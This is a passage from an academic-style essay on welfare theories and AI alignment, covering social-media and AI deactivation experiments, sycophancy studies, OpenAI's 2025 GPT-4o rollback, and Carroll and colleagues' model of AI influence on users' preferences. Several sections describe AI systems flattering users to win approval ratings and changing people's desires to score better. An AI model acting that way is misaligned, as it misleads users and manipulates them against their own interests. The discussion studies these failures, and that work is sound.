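Those who would leave the estimate alone can point out that a system will rarely be sure it has met such a woman. Suppose she says she wants to ruin her health, and the system thinks there is a 5% chance that she means it wholeheartedly and a 95% chance that she has the original smoker's desires and is going through a bad week. The expected score for giving her a cigarette is 0.05 × 5 − 0.95 × 1 = −0.7, so the system should not give her one. This conclusion requires only a sound view of what people usually want, not an outside standard. But the expected score becomes positive once the chance that she means it passes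 one in six, so anyone who takes this position has to accept that, with enough evidence, the system should help her ruin her health.

Defenders of a filter can reply that relying on an outside standard is acceptable. Gabriel thinks that disagreement about wellbeing is relatively narrow and that most people accept some core elements of it, such as physical health. He also thinks an AI aligned with people's interests would have the advantage of not assisting in self-harm. A modest filter could exclude only desires for severe and lasting damage to oneself, leaving people free to choose their music or career. *Utility, informed preference, or happiness* suggests a more thorough version, in which happiness is the ultimate aim but satisfying people's preferences may be the best policy in most instances. The standard is then explicit and open to debate.

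But even a modest filter gives up the claim that welfare consists in satisfying desires, and it also needs limits. Sen and Williams warn that a utilitarian who discounts preferences based on confused thinking, and who regards every rival morality as confused, could discount the preferences of everyone who disagrees with him. A rule against desires for severe harm to oneself could exclude the desires of a mountaineer or a hunger striker, and it might have excluded Freud's. Its designers would have to explain why these people know what is good for them and the smoker does not. If they answer that the mountaineer has a worthwhile aim, they need an account of which aims are worthwhile. They could instead answer that the smoker would change her mind on reflection, but that again relies on predicting her desires, and the example assumes that she would not change her mind.

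## Whether people's choices track how well their lives go

Experiments can help show how often people choose things that make their lives worse. Researchers in these experiments have to compare people's choices with something other than a choice, such as mood, loneliness or satisfaction with life.

### Paying people to leave Facebook

In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) asked 2,743 American Facebook users how much they would need to be paid to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. The median answer was $100. Among the users who would accept less than $102, the researchers paid a randomly chosen group to deactivate and did not pay the rest.

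Leaving Facebook freed about an hour a day, and people spent more time watching television alone and seeing family and friends. They also knew less about the news and held less polarised political views. Their subjective wellbeing, measured with questions on topics such as happiness, life satisfaction and anxiety, rose by about 0.09 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of the population to about the 54th percentile.

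The prices imply that these users gave up something valuable and needed money to make up for it, even though the surveys suggest they were on average slightly better off without it.

People who had been away from Facebook also used it less afterwards and asked for less money to give it up again. Allcott and colleagues conclude that traditional measures may overstate what consumers gain from Facebook. The Stanford Daily's *Stanford-NYU study finds emotional and social benefits of disengaging from Facebook* quotes their suggestion that addiction and projection bias may lead people to use Facebook more than they otherwise would. Projection bias is the tendency to assume that one's tastes will not change, as when a hungry shopper buys too much food.

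An average gain of 0.09 doesn't show that most users were choosing badly, since the average would be the same if a third of them gained 0.27 and the rest gained nothing. The experiment also left out people who wanted more than $102 to deactivate Facebook, and they may get the most from it.

Later trials found smaller effects on mood. Before the 2020 election, a team that included Allcott and researchers at Meta ran trials with about 35,000 users of Facebook and Instagram. People who left for six weeks improved more than those who left for one week on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety, by 0.060 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.041 for Instagram.

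In a 2017 experiment by Roberto Mosquera and colleagues with 1,765 people, participants valued a week of Facebook at $67 on average. Those who went without it for a week reported being less depressed, but they then valued Facebook more than before. One possible reason this differs from the four-week result is that people mainly notice what they have missed after one week, but have found other things to do after four. A value learner could draw opposite conclusions about what people want, depending on whether it observed a short break or a long one.

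The price someone asks also depends on what everyone else is doing. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues found that American college students wanted $59 on average to leave TikTok for four weeks if other students stayed, but would have paid $28 for everyone, including themselves, to leave. A student who stays because her friends are there may not be making a mistake. Her choice shows that she would rather be on TikTok with them than off it alone, but it doesn't show that TikTok makes her life better.

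### Two weeks without AI assistants

*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar trial with 625 Americans. All used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and were willing to give up AI assistants for $40 a week. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services for two weeks in the treatment group (306 people) and one day in the control group (319 people).

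Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the treatment group, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile of loneliness to about the 46th. Two weeks after the trial ended, the difference was 0.16. During the two weeks without AI, participants also met more people in person and felt better supported, with no detectable change in their working hours.

Few of the participants had been using ChatGPT mainly for company, and about 84% said they used it most often for productivity. When they couldn't use it, some asked relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas, which may have led them to talk to people they otherwise wouldn't have.

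Zhao and colleagues found no significant effect on emotional state or broader psychological wellbeing. A hedonist could therefore conclude that these people lost little by using AI, while an objective list theorist who counts friendship as part of welfare might be more concerned.

The effect on loneliness is also uncertain. The researchers chose their sample size to detect an effect of 0.3, and when a trial finds an effect much smaller than it was designed to detect, the estimate is often too large. Surveying each person repeatedly made this trial more precise, but 26% of the control group and 14% of the treatment group didn't complete the final survey. Treatment participants could earn an $80 bonus and controls less than $6. The money might have improved people's mood, though it is less clear why it would lead them to see more people. Some breaches of the ban, however, probably made the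 effect look smaller.

The trial gives less information about choice than the Facebook experiment did. Someone who accepts $40 a week values two weeks of AI at no more than $80, but could value it at $5 or $75. Two weeks after the trial, the treatment group reported using AI less than the control group did. Among the 326 participants who shared their ChatGPT records, however, the groups did not differ significantly, so it is unclear whether the break changed what people chose.

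### Agreeable chatbots

Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to flatter its users or agree with them more than it should. It can affect personal advice as well as factual answers. In an example from Cheng and colleagues (2025), a user says she thinks she did something wrong. A reply that she did nothing wrong contradicts her, but it may still be flattery.

*맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (Lee, 2026) describes an experiment that Braden Hall and William Hart published that year in *Computers in Human Behavior*. Each of the 438 participants picked a relationship problem of their own and discussed it with one of three chatbots. One affirmed the participant's view, one challenged it, and the third was a popular model with no special instructions. Participants enjoyed the affirming chatbot more than the challenging one and were keener to use it again. But those who used the challenging chatbot felt they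 had learned more, and they wrote longer and more thoughtful replies. The popular model had much the same effects as the affirming chatbot.

Each participant used only one chatbot, so the study can't show whether people prefer the one they learn less from. Someone who had tried both might have chosen the challenging one because she learned more from it, or the affirming one because she wanted comfort that evening. Hall and Hart also measured whether people felt they had learned, not whether they later handled the relationship better.

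*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng et al., 2026) examines more serious consequences. It found that AI models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than human advisers did in response to the same requests for personal advice. It also reports three experiments with more than 2,000 people (described in PsyPost's *artificial intelligence flatters users into bad behavior*). In two of them, participants read about disputes in which they were supposedly in the wrong, then received either a flattering reply or one that challenged them. In the third, they discussed a real dispute of their own with a chatbot over eight rounds of messages.

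Flattery made people more convinced that they were right and less willing to make amends, yet they trusted the flattering AI models more and preferred them. Participants rated flattering and non-flattering models as equally objective (Stanford University, 2026), so they don't seem to have knowingly accepted worse advice in return for comfort. Some of the harm may also fall on other people, such as a friend who never gets an apology, and that harm isn't evidence of whether the user is worse off.

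Gadget's *What happens when AI disagrees with you?* reports a University of Michigan experiment in which 482 American adults each chose what to do in an imagined dilemma, such as whether to forgive a partner who had cheated. Agreement from a chatbot made them more confident in their choice. Disagreement did not significantly reduce their confidence, but it made them less interested in using AI for similar conversations. A company that measured success by return visits would therefore learn that disagreement drives users away, but not whether forgiving the partner was the right choice.

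OpenAI made a related mistake in 2025. On 25 April it updated GPT-4o, then one of the models behind ChatGPT, and on 28 April it began withdrawing the update because the model had become noticeably sycophantic. According to Lee, OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened an older reward that had limited sycophancy. OpenAI also says in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* that small trials suggested users liked the new model, while some expert testers thought it seemed slightly off.

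This is a clear case of a system learning what people approved of in the moment and becoming worse by its makers' own standards. Many users complained once they saw how the model behaved. Their complaints expressed preferences too, so the case doesn't show that OpenAI had stopped caring about preferences. OpenAI had to decide whether to give more weight to the complaints, which were about the kind of assistant users wanted, or to the thumbs-up ratings, which were about single answers.

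### What a correlation leaves open

PhillyVoice's *AI chatbot companions could be making adults more lonely, new study finds* (2026) reports a Stanford study of more than 1,000 users of Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters. Under 12% said companionship was their main reason for using it, but half described their chatbot in terms such as "friend" or "romantic partner". Heavy use was associated with lower wellbeing among people with few friends and relatives to rely on.

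The study, published in *Nature Human Behaviour*, is correlational. The researchers did not assign anyone to use a chatbot or to stop. Using chatbots might make people unhappy, unhappiness might lead people to use chatbots, or something else, such as a divorce, might cause both. A user with low wellbeing might also be even worse off without the chatbot. The study doesn't observe what she would otherwise have done, so it can't show that she chose badly.

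A follow-up study, *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), narrows the possibilities a little. It surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who were still heavily engaged with chatbots tended to report slightly lower wellbeing, after adjusting for their earlier wellbeing. Spending less time with other people in person accounted for most of this link. But the second survey measured chatbot use, time with others and wellbeing at the same time. Someone whose closest friend moved away between the surveys might have seen fewer people, felt worse and talked to chatbots more, without the chatbots causing any of it. Nearly two thirds of the original participants were also missing from the second survey.

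Shorter experiments have more favourable results. In Harvard Thinking's *When lonely hearts turn to AI*, Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School says that people feel less lonely after talking to a caring chatbot than before, and that the loneliest benefit most. People get the same relief each day for a week, but don't start the next day any less lonely. Greg Epstein, a chaplain at Harvard and MIT, thinks this pattern suggests the technology is addictive.

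But painkillers also wear off, and people with chronic pain have good reason to take them again. If a chatbot makes a lonely man feel better for an hour every evening and changes nothing else, a hedonist should count those hours as a benefit. The objection is stronger if the chatbot also stops him from calling his brother, because choosing it may then make his year worse overall even if it improves every evening he spends with it.

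### Wanting and liking

Choice and enjoyment can also diverge because they depend partly on different brain systems. The neuroscientists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson call the pull towards a reward "wanting" and the pleasure of getting it "liking". Rats that have lost nearly all the dopamine in certain brain areas will starve beside food unless someone feeds them, yet they still show facial reactions of pleasure when they taste sugar. Mice with unusually high dopamine work harder for sugar but don't seem to enjoy it more.

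Berridge and Robinson argue that addictive drugs make the wanting system more sensitive to cues, so an addict can want a drug more while liking it no better, or even less. A smoker might therefore light up nine out of ten times she sees a packet, even though most of the cigarettes give her little pleasure. Her choices would be a poor measure of how much she enjoys smoking, though they would accurately reflect how much seeing the packet makes her want to smoke.

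A study of cigarette taxes is consistent with this. Jonathan Gruber and Sendhil Mullainathan compared tax changes with surveys in the United States and Canada, and found that people who were likely to smoke became happier as taxes rose. If smokers were choosing well, higher taxes should have left them worse off. The study is weaker evidence than the Facebook experiment, because it inferred who was likely to smoke from personal characteristics and nobody assigned the taxes at random. The result is also an average, so higher prices could easily have hurt the woman who had weighed the danger and decided to smoke.

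Some chatbot users describe a similar struggle. UBC's *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* reports an analysis of 334 Reddit posts by people who thought they were or might be addicted to chatbots. One wrote of repeatedly deleting an app and downloading it again, but also said chatting was the only thing that still felt exciting, so this isn't simply wanting without liking. The posts show that such conflicts exist, but not how common they are, because the researchers picked posts by people who were worried about addiction.

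A desire theorist can accept Berridge and Robinson's neuroscience. Heathwood already distinguishes being disposed to pursue something from finding it appealing, and what Berridge and Robinson call "wanting" is closer to the disposition. Their work is a bigger problem for anyone who treats a choice as direct evidence of what appeals to a person.

### What people would choose and what would make them happier

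People sometimes choose one option while expecting another to make them happier. Daniel Benjamin, Ori Heffetz and colleagues tested this in *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier? What Do You Think You Would Choose?* (2012). They gave about 2,700 people, including patients in a doctor's waiting room and Cornell students, a series of imagined decisions. One compared an $80,000 job that allowed seven and a half hours of sleep a night with a $140,000 job that allowed six. The researchers asked which job people would choose and which would give them a happier or more satisfying life.

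The two answers matched roughly four times in five, but the mismatches were systematic. More people chose the higher-paid job than expected it to make them happier. Across the decisions, people also valued a sense of purpose, control over their lives, social status and their family's happiness beyond what these added to their own predicted happiness.

The decisions were imaginary, and people may be wrong about what would make them happy. The same team addressed the first limitation in a 2014 study of 561 American medical students who had just ranked the hospitals where they hoped to train, a real choice that would affect years of their lives. The students again weighted features such as prestige differently in their rankings than in their predictions of wellbeing. Their rankings were closer to predicted life satisfaction than to predicted happiness.

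A student who picks the prestigious hospital while expecting to be less happy there has decided that something matters more than her own happiness, whereas a Facebook user who underestimates how pleasant a month away would be has made a mistake about their mood. If the student is putting her family's happiness first, the scope problem arises again, and her choice may be good for them but bad for her.

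### What the gaps prove

To get from the Facebook experiment to the conclusion that users were harming themselves, one needs an argument like this:

1. Users chose to be on Facebook.
2. They felt better off it.
3. Feeling better made their lives go better, and nothing they lost by leaving made up for it.

The experiment supports the first two steps, at least on average. The third is a claim about welfare, and a desire theorist can reject it for a user who cares about keeping up with the news, since people who left Facebook knew less about the news. A hedonist will accept it, but rejected the constitutive claim before seeing any data. Gaps between choice and mood are therefore unlikely to settle their dispute.

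These experiments matter more for the claim that choices are evidence of welfare. Anyone who thinks mood is at least part of welfare can use them to judge when that evidence is good. When Benjamin and colleagues asked people to imagine making decisions, people usually chose what they thought would make them happier. Choices are less reliable evidence when they involve habit-forming products, flattery, or services people use because their friends do. An AI system could give choices less weight in those areas and still trust them in others, such as what someone orders for lunch.

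A gap between what people choose and what they later endorse is harder for a desire theorist to dismiss, because both the choice and the endorsement reflect the person's own desires. Suppose a woman asks for $100 to leave Facebook, spends four weeks away, and says afterwards that she is glad she left. She now knows more about life without it, so an informed-desire theorist has reason to trust her later judgement. If that judgement is right, her original choice did not reflect what was good for her, even judged by her own desires.

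Someone who defines welfare by choices could reply that Facebook was good for the woman before her break and stopped being good for her when her preference changed. This reply is consistent, but it implies that nobody ever discovers that an earlier choice was bad for them. It also implies that the woman learned nothing about her own good, though she seems to be saying that she did.

Later endorsement can mislead too. Mosquera's participants valued Facebook more after their week away, so a rule that always used the later valuation would favour staying on Facebook after this experiment and leaving after the other. The break may also have changed what people wanted instead of helping them discover it, which is a bigger problem when an AI system causes the change.

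Sycophancy may leave no gap for these methods to detect. Users enjoy the flattering chatbot, trust it, consider it objective and want to return, so their choices match their mood and perhaps their later judgement. A critic who says that a user is nevertheless worse off has to appeal to something else, such as the value of knowing the truth about a quarrel, or what the user would want if she knew that the chatbot was flattering her.

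An experiment could test the second possibility. After the conversation, researchers could tell each participant how they had instructed the chatbot, show her what the other version would have said, and ask which one she wished she had talked to. If most participants now preferred the more critical chatbot, informed-desire theorists would have good evidence that the original preference was a poor guide to the participants' welfare. If most still preferred the flattery, a perfectionist could still object to it, but only against the participants' informed wishes.

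## When the system changes the desires it learns from

An assistant can bring a person's life into line with her desires by changing her life or by changing her desires. Suppose Nora has long wanted to write a novel, a desire with a weight of 5, but has not written a page. The assistant could help her write. Or it could send her stories every evening and stop mentioning her novel, until she no longer wants to write and instead has a desire of equal weight for stories it can always supply.

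This outcome scores +5 by her later desires but −5 by her original wish, because the novel is still unwritten. The fit formula F doesn't specify which time its weights come from, so it can give either score and doesn't determine which one is her welfare. The choice affects what the assistant does. If its help would give her a 40% chance of finishing the novel, helping has an expected score of 0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 5 = −1. An assistant that maximises fit with the desires she ends up with will therefore replace the wish, which scores +5, and it would score higher still by giving her a taste of weight 10.

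A desire theorist might refuse to count the new taste, because creating a desire in order to satisfy it seems to benefit nobody. The later score then drops from +5 to 0, but 0 is higher than −1, so deleting the wish still looks better than helping.

Changing someone's desires can be kind. Zinke, in *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)*, describes a teenager who longs to be a pop star but has a terrible voice that lessons can't improve. A parent who got her interested in painting would probably be doing her a favour. But if satisfaction is all that matters, much stranger changes are favours too. Zinke imagines a machine that deletes all of a person's unsatisfied preferences and makes her want, as strongly as possible, whatever is already the case, such as that the last dinosaur died on a Tuesday. Rawls's bare persons would use the machine, because they would give up any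 conviction for more satisfaction.

Nora might also want to keep wanting to write. This gives her little protection, because the assistant can remove that wish first and then the ambition, and no desire she still has will be frustrated. Zinke considers a rule that we should satisfy existing preferences where we can and change them only where we can't. The rule would protect Nora's ambition and still let the parent suggest painting. But Zinke points out that the aim of satisfying preferences gives no reason to favour the ones a person has now. The reason has to come from elsewhere, such as the value of being the author of one's own preferences.

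### Sour grapes

Philosophers discussed a version of this problem decades before anyone worried about AI assistants. In the fable, a hungry fox cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster (2016), in *Sour grapes*, a chapter first published in 1983, calls such preferences adaptive because the fox has adjusted what he wants to what he can get. The fox stopped wanting the grapes only because he was sure he couldn't have them, so his preference is a poor justification for keeping them from him. Yet a utilitarian who counts satisfied wants would find no loss in doing so. The preface to the reissued book adds an objection it attributes to Elster, that if people's preferences adapted without limit, anything we did would satisfy them, and the instruction to satisfy preferences would give no guidance.

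LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* explains that Elster had in mind an unconscious process that relieves the discomfort of wanting something out of reach. Sen was more concerned with people who have lived with deprivation for so long that they hope for very little. Suppose a girl's desire to go to school has weight 5, but her village has no school, so her score is −5. If she gives up the wish after a few years, her score rises to 0, and a government that measured welfare by fit could record an improvement without building a school.

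In *Adaptive preferences and women's options* (2001), Nussbaum concludes that some existing preferences are a bad basis for social policy. Elsewhere she discusses Vasanti, who stayed in an abusive marriage for years before leaving. Nussbaum would assess a life like Vasanti's by her own list of capabilities, not by the woman's preferences.

Bruckner's *In defense of adaptive preferences* argues that many adaptive preferences are fully rational and worth pursuing, which is a good reason to be careful with this conclusion. A dancer who injures her knee and comes to love teaching has adapted to having fewer options, but it would be odd to tell her that her new career does not really benefit her. Almost everyone's desires have adapted to some extent, since people mostly want jobs that exist. If the girl's resignation is a problem and the dancer's love of teaching is not, the explanation can't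 simply be that the girl adapted.

Discounting people's preferences can also be disrespectful. A woman who says she values her traditional marriage may have thought about it harder than the researcher who attributes her answer to her upbringing. And someone who puts up with bad conditions may not prefer them. A woman might stay with a violent husband because she has no money and nowhere to go, while wanting very much to live without violence. In that case, we can judge her situation to be bad for her without overruling her preferences.

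Nora's case is worse than the fox's in one respect. The assistant changes her desires and is also scored on whether they are satisfied, whereas nobody made the fox dislike grapes in order to report that he was satisfied.

### Carroll and colleagues' eight rules

In the assistance game, θ, the parameter that describes what a person wants, stays fixed throughout. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, let it change. In their model, θ covers anything that affects how a person evaluates events, including her beliefs and emotions. At each step the system takes an action a in state s, and the action can affect both the next state and the next θ:

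T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

T is the probability of moving to state s′ and parameter θ′. Each θ has its own reward function, so an event can be good under one θ and bad under another. Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous when no policy is best under every θ the person could come to have.

In an example from Carroll and colleagues, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. The first exposure scores −100 by his original standards, but it turns him into a believer, and each later exposure scores +100 by his new ones. The total becomes positive at the third exposure, so a system maximising the sum of his reactions would then do better by influencing him. This seems plainly bad, but the same numbers could describe a boy who hates the violin until he can play it. Carroll and colleagues point out that changing the story can change our verdict while the mathematics stays the same,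 which suggests that the model alone may not determine the right way to score a change.

They compare eight rules for which desires to count. To see what the rules permit, we score Nora once a year for ten years. If the assistant replaces her wish, it supplies stories from the start and her desires change after one year. If it helps her, she finishes the novel after four years. Replacement scores −5 + 9 × 5 = 40 by her desires at the time, and helping scores −4 × 5 + 6 × 5 = 10.

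| Rule | Desires used for scoring | Result for Nora |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Each year's desires, for that year | Replaces the wish (40 against 10) |
| Final reward | The desires she ends with, for all ten years | Replaces the wish (50 against 10) |
| Initial reward | The desires she starts with, for all ten years | Helps her write (10 against −50) |
| Natural shifts | The desires she would have had each year without the assistant | Helps her write, if she would have kept the wish |
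| Constrained real-time | Each year's desires, but the assistant must not alter how they develop | Cannot replace the wish, and cannot help if writing would change her |
| Myopic reward | This year's desires, for this year only | Has no reason to begin a four-year project |
| Privileged reward | One set that somebody selects as correct | Depends on the set |
| ParetoUD | Every set she could come to have | Acts only if no set ranks the result below doing nothing |

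Carroll and colleagues think existing systems already resemble some of these rules. Recommender systems that maximise clicks over time are close to the real-time rule. Training a chatbot on ratings that people give after reading its answers can be close to the final rule, which places the fewest limits on influence because it ignores what the person wanted beforehand. They prove that, in a simple class of cases with one irreversible change, a real-time system that plans far enough ahead will always make the change if the changed person would yield a higher average reward. Planning over a shorter period removes some incentives to influence people but not others, since clickbait gets clicks immediately and loses the user's trust only later.

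The initial rule protects Nora's ambition, but it would also keep her writing if she came to hate it in the second year. It also doesn't stop a system from changing people. In a case adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would dislike the life once he had it. A system that scores outcomes by his initial desires would persuade him to become a poet, then keep encouraging him while he was miserable.

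ParetoUD is one of Carroll and colleagues' own proposals. It accepts a policy π only if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π₀) for every θ

where EU_θ is expected total reward according to θ and π₀ is the policy of doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, it excludes any that another passing policy beats by one θ and at least equals by the rest. If Nora would never have written the novel alone, replacing her wish passes the first part, because her original desires give −50 either way. The second part rules it out as long as the assistant could supply the stories and help with the novel too.

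This is a reasonable answer, but the rule often forbids every action, as it does for Bob's system. The rule also becomes stricter as systems become more persuasive. If the assistant could make Nora despise novels, that possible contempt would count against helping her write one, even if the assistant never caused it.

Carroll and colleagues assume throughout that the system knows a person's possible desires and how they change, so better data would not remove the difficulty. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help friends whose desires are changing even though they have no theory for doing so.

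### Later work

*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) considers moral judgements that shift while people are giving feedback to an AI system. If a person is working out what she thinks, her later answers deserve more weight. If she is answering partly at random, the training method should allow for noise. Choosing between these treatments requires knowing what caused her answers to change.

*Constructive Alignment* objects that doing nothing always satisfies ParetoUD's test against inaction, and proposes limits on influence instead. A system should avoid setting a person's short-term wants against her deeper values, leaving her with regrets, or making her factual beliefs less accurate. When it is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open. There is also a cap on how far it may move her preferences:

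Δₜ ≤ δ at every time t, and Σ Δₜ ≤ B

Δₜ is the distance between the preferences expected with the system and those expected under some baseline, such as no intervention or, for a pupil, a human tutor. The limit δ rules out sudden changes, and B stops the assistant from gradually replacing Nora's wish. But a cap that protects her wish could also stop a system from helping the smoker lose her craving. *Constructive Alignment* accepts that a no-intervention baseline is unsuitable for addiction, and that the limits depend on judgements about which changes are improvements.

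Economists face a related problem when they argue that competitive markets are efficient, because they usually judge efficiency by people's preferences. *Post-AGI Economies* (2026) allows that autonomy could be just one more thing people prefer, provided their preferences are stable, informed and free from manipulation. But autonomy is also a condition under which people form preferences, and it is in doubt once engineers can design systems to shape those preferences. A companion paper, also called *Post-AGI Economies* (2026), examines the standard claim that a government can reach any efficient outcome by redistributing income and leaving the rest to prices. It argues that the claim needs extra conditions if AI systems can alter people's preferences.

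In the August preprint *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, Ruan (2026) argues that AI systems can change which desires people notice, how strong those desires are, how people rank them and which seem achievable. A system can then become very good at satisfying wants it helped to create. Ruan concludes that purchases and time spent on a service do not on their own show that users are better off, and that satisfying an induced preference is not the same as flourishing. Ruan proposes measuring value by people's lasting capabilities to flourish, with preferences and prices as partial signals.

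The argument is persuasive against treating choices as evidence of welfare. If the assistant gives Nora a taste for stories, her continuing to choose them shows that its influence worked, but very little about whether her life is better. The argument is less decisive against the claim that satisfying preferences constitutes welfare. A desire theorist who counts whatever desires people have can reply that Nora's new taste is real and that satisfying it benefits her. Ruan's distinction between induced preferences and informed, revisable commitments assumes that this reply is wrong. Parents, teachers and advertisers also induce preferences, so a defender could fairly ask why only a machine's influence should disqualify a preference. Ruan also offers no new data on how strongly current systems shape what people want.

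### Testing whether a change is legitimate

Ruan asks for stronger safeguards as a system's influence grows. These include disclosure, a way to refuse or leave, a person's later endorsement of the change, and the ability to revise one's aims. Each of these safeguards would catch some bad changes.

Giving people information is the easiest way of changing their desires to defend. But accurate information can be selective. The assistant might tell Nora only how few first novels find a publisher, and her beliefs could become more accurate while her ambition faded. If it had to tell her that it was steering her away from her novel, she could object while she still wanted to write it.

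The advantage of consent is that Nora gives it on the basis of her original desires. If she found her ambition a torment and asked to be rid of it, replacing it would seem much less objectionable. But her consent counts only if the assistant hasn't already shaped her desires, since it could produce the consent in the same way as the taste for stories. Some legitimate changes don't require consent, as when people come to love jazz or a friend's children. Consent seems most important when a system is deliberately trying to change someone.

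A user's later endorsement of what a system did is weak evidence by itself. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks an AI assistant to keep her on a healthy diet and refuse any later requests for junk food. The assistant learns that soothing her worries about health satisfies her more than encouraging her to eat well. At the end she is content and approves of what it did, though the same outcome would have horrified her at the start. Her endorsement would be stronger evidence if she gave it after some months without the assistant and after learning what it had done and why.

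That makes the ability to revise especially useful, because it lets influences other than the system reach her. If Nora stopped using the assistant for a while and spent time with friends who write, the old wish might return. Being free to return to writing is not enough, since she may not want to. Reversibility can't be a strict requirement either, because some of the best changes, such as learning to read, are almost impossible to undo.

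A change that passed all four tests would be hard to object to on Nora's behalf. None of the tests measures how well her desires fit the world, so a desire theorist who adopts them has added a condition about where desires come from. That condition probably does not belong in a definition of welfare. If the assistant has already replaced Nora's wish without her consent, and the wish will not come back, refusing her the stories because of how she came to like them would leave her with neither the novel nor the stories. The tests are more convincing as limits on what a system may do to someone's desires than as a way to decide which satisfied desires benefit that person.

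## Whether an AI system needs a definition of welfare

A developer doesn't need a theory of what makes people's lives go well to forbid an assistant from secretly changing their desires. Perhaps rules like this could replace a definition of welfare altogether.

Much of the research on value alignment already proceeds without a definition of what people value. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) annotated 94 papers and found that most do not define human values and use preferences as a stand-in. Their sample may exaggerate the pattern, since every paper in it cites at least one of four well-known works on assistants or training from human feedback. Other researchers have deliberately set out alternatives to preferences.

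### The norms of a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that the human feedback used in training consists of judgements of "goodness-of-a-kind", like the judgement that something is a good watch, rather than judgements of what is good for the user. Annotators who compare clips of a robot judge how well it achieves its goal, and those who compare a chatbot's answers judge how well each one follows the instructions, or how truthful or harmless it is. An annotator can rate a clear explanation of pension rules highly without knowing whether the person who asked for it ought to retire.

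On this account, the ratings are data about a standard, such as helpfulness, which the system learns to approximate. The account is fairly accurate for paid annotators who follow written criteria. It is less convincing for the thumbs-up ratings that ChatGPT's users gave in 2025, because they were rating answers to their own questions and may simply have enjoyed the answers. In both cases, a rating of one answer is little evidence of how someone's year is going, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues expect models trained on such ratings to generalise poorly to other contexts.

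They propose aligning each system with the norms of its role. A route planner only needs to meet the standards of route planning, while a general-purpose assistant should meet the ideal of a good assistant. In their sketch, such an assistant remains unsure what a person wants and doesn't assume that her preferences in one setting carry over to another. When her options are hard to compare, it helps her make an informed choice without trying to optimise her life. It recognises that her values can take priority over her immediate requests, and it doesn't manipulate those values. It also respects other people, so it might try to calm an angry user who wants to hurt someone, and might refuse to help.

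But it is unclear which role a household assistant should play for the smoker. A good tobacconist sells her cigarettes, while a good doctor advises her to stop. The norms of these roles are clear partly because each role has a limited purpose. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) gives the example of a hospital, where nurses may emphasise holistic care and physicians accurate diagnosis, but both professions accept a duty to benefit the patient. A general-purpose assistant has no single good to promote, so telling it to be a good assistant does not determine how far it should behave like a doctor.

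Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think society will have to negotiate norms for AI assistants that everyone affected can accept. Li warns that the results may depend on which communities have the means to take part. Welfare would still come up in a fair negotiation, because people choosing an assistant's norms would want to know how living with it would affect them.

### Principles that people with different values could accept

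Gabriel, who distinguished following a person's preferences from serving her interests, looks for fair principles that people would endorse on reflection even though their moral beliefs differ. He does not think developers have to find the true moral theory. More data on behaviour cannot replace the search for fair principles, because developers would still have to choose whose behaviour to learn from and whether to leave out people who behave badly.

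He also doubts that engineers can build a system first and load any values they like later. Reinforcement learning maximises a total, so it suits utilitarian theories. It is less clear how to make such a system respect rights that no gain in the total may override. A developer who puts off the moral question may therefore have already favoured one answer to it.

Some principles for assistants should be easy to agree on. A hedonist, a desire theorist and an objective list theorist could all accept, for different reasons, that an assistant should warn a user about a serious danger she doesn't know of. They are more likely to disagree about whether it should keep ordering cigarettes for someone who knows the risks of smoking.

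Rawls's veil of ignorance is one way to look for a fair rule. Suppose someone must choose the rule without knowing whether she is the woman who has decided to smoke or the one who has spent five years trying to stop. An assistant that hides the cigarettes would annoy the first woman and might save the second from lung disease. The chooser needs a view of welfare if she compares these outcomes by how badly each woman's life would go, but not if she compares them by primary goods such as liberty. Using primary goods, she will probably choose an assistant that obeys. But that rule suits people who want to be left alone better than people who want help. Nagel made a similar complaint, that primary goods suit some plans of life better than others.

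### Thick models of value

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) objects that preferences mix values with cravings, fashions and social pressure. It also argues that writing values down in ordinary prose is not enough. For example, if a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam, an assistant told to "be helpful" could supply them, refuse so that she learns, or explain the ideas without giving the answers.

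Edelman and colleagues call their alternative thick models of value, which are structured descriptions that restrict what can count as a value and record the reasons behind it. They compare these models to a grammar, which constrains how people form sentences but leaves them free to choose what to say.

In one such model, from the draft *Values, Preferences, Meaningful Choice* (Edelman, 2021), values are policies about what to pay attention to. Being honest with friends can be a value in this sense. Someone who decides to be more honest with her friends may come to see honesty as part of what a good friendship is, and would go on being honest even if she could get the same benefits some other way. A driver's policy of watching the road is not a value, because the driver does it to avoid a crash and would happily let a machine do it.

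An interviewer can test whether someone values an activity for its own sake by asking whether she would let a clone do it for her. If Nora would rather write her novel herself, paying attention to her writing is probably one of her values. If she would let the clone write it while she gave interviews about it, she probably wants the novel as a means to something else.

Edelman and colleagues describe a larger exercise in which a language model interviewed people about difficult requests, such as how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl considering an abortion. Some participants first said that the assistant should tell her not to have one, because of the Bible. On reflection, they paid attention to other considerations, such as whether she could talk to a mentor with more life experience. Participants then judged whether someone would become wiser by moving from one value to another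 in that situation, and an algorithm used these judgements to find the values the group considered wisest. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value did not win.

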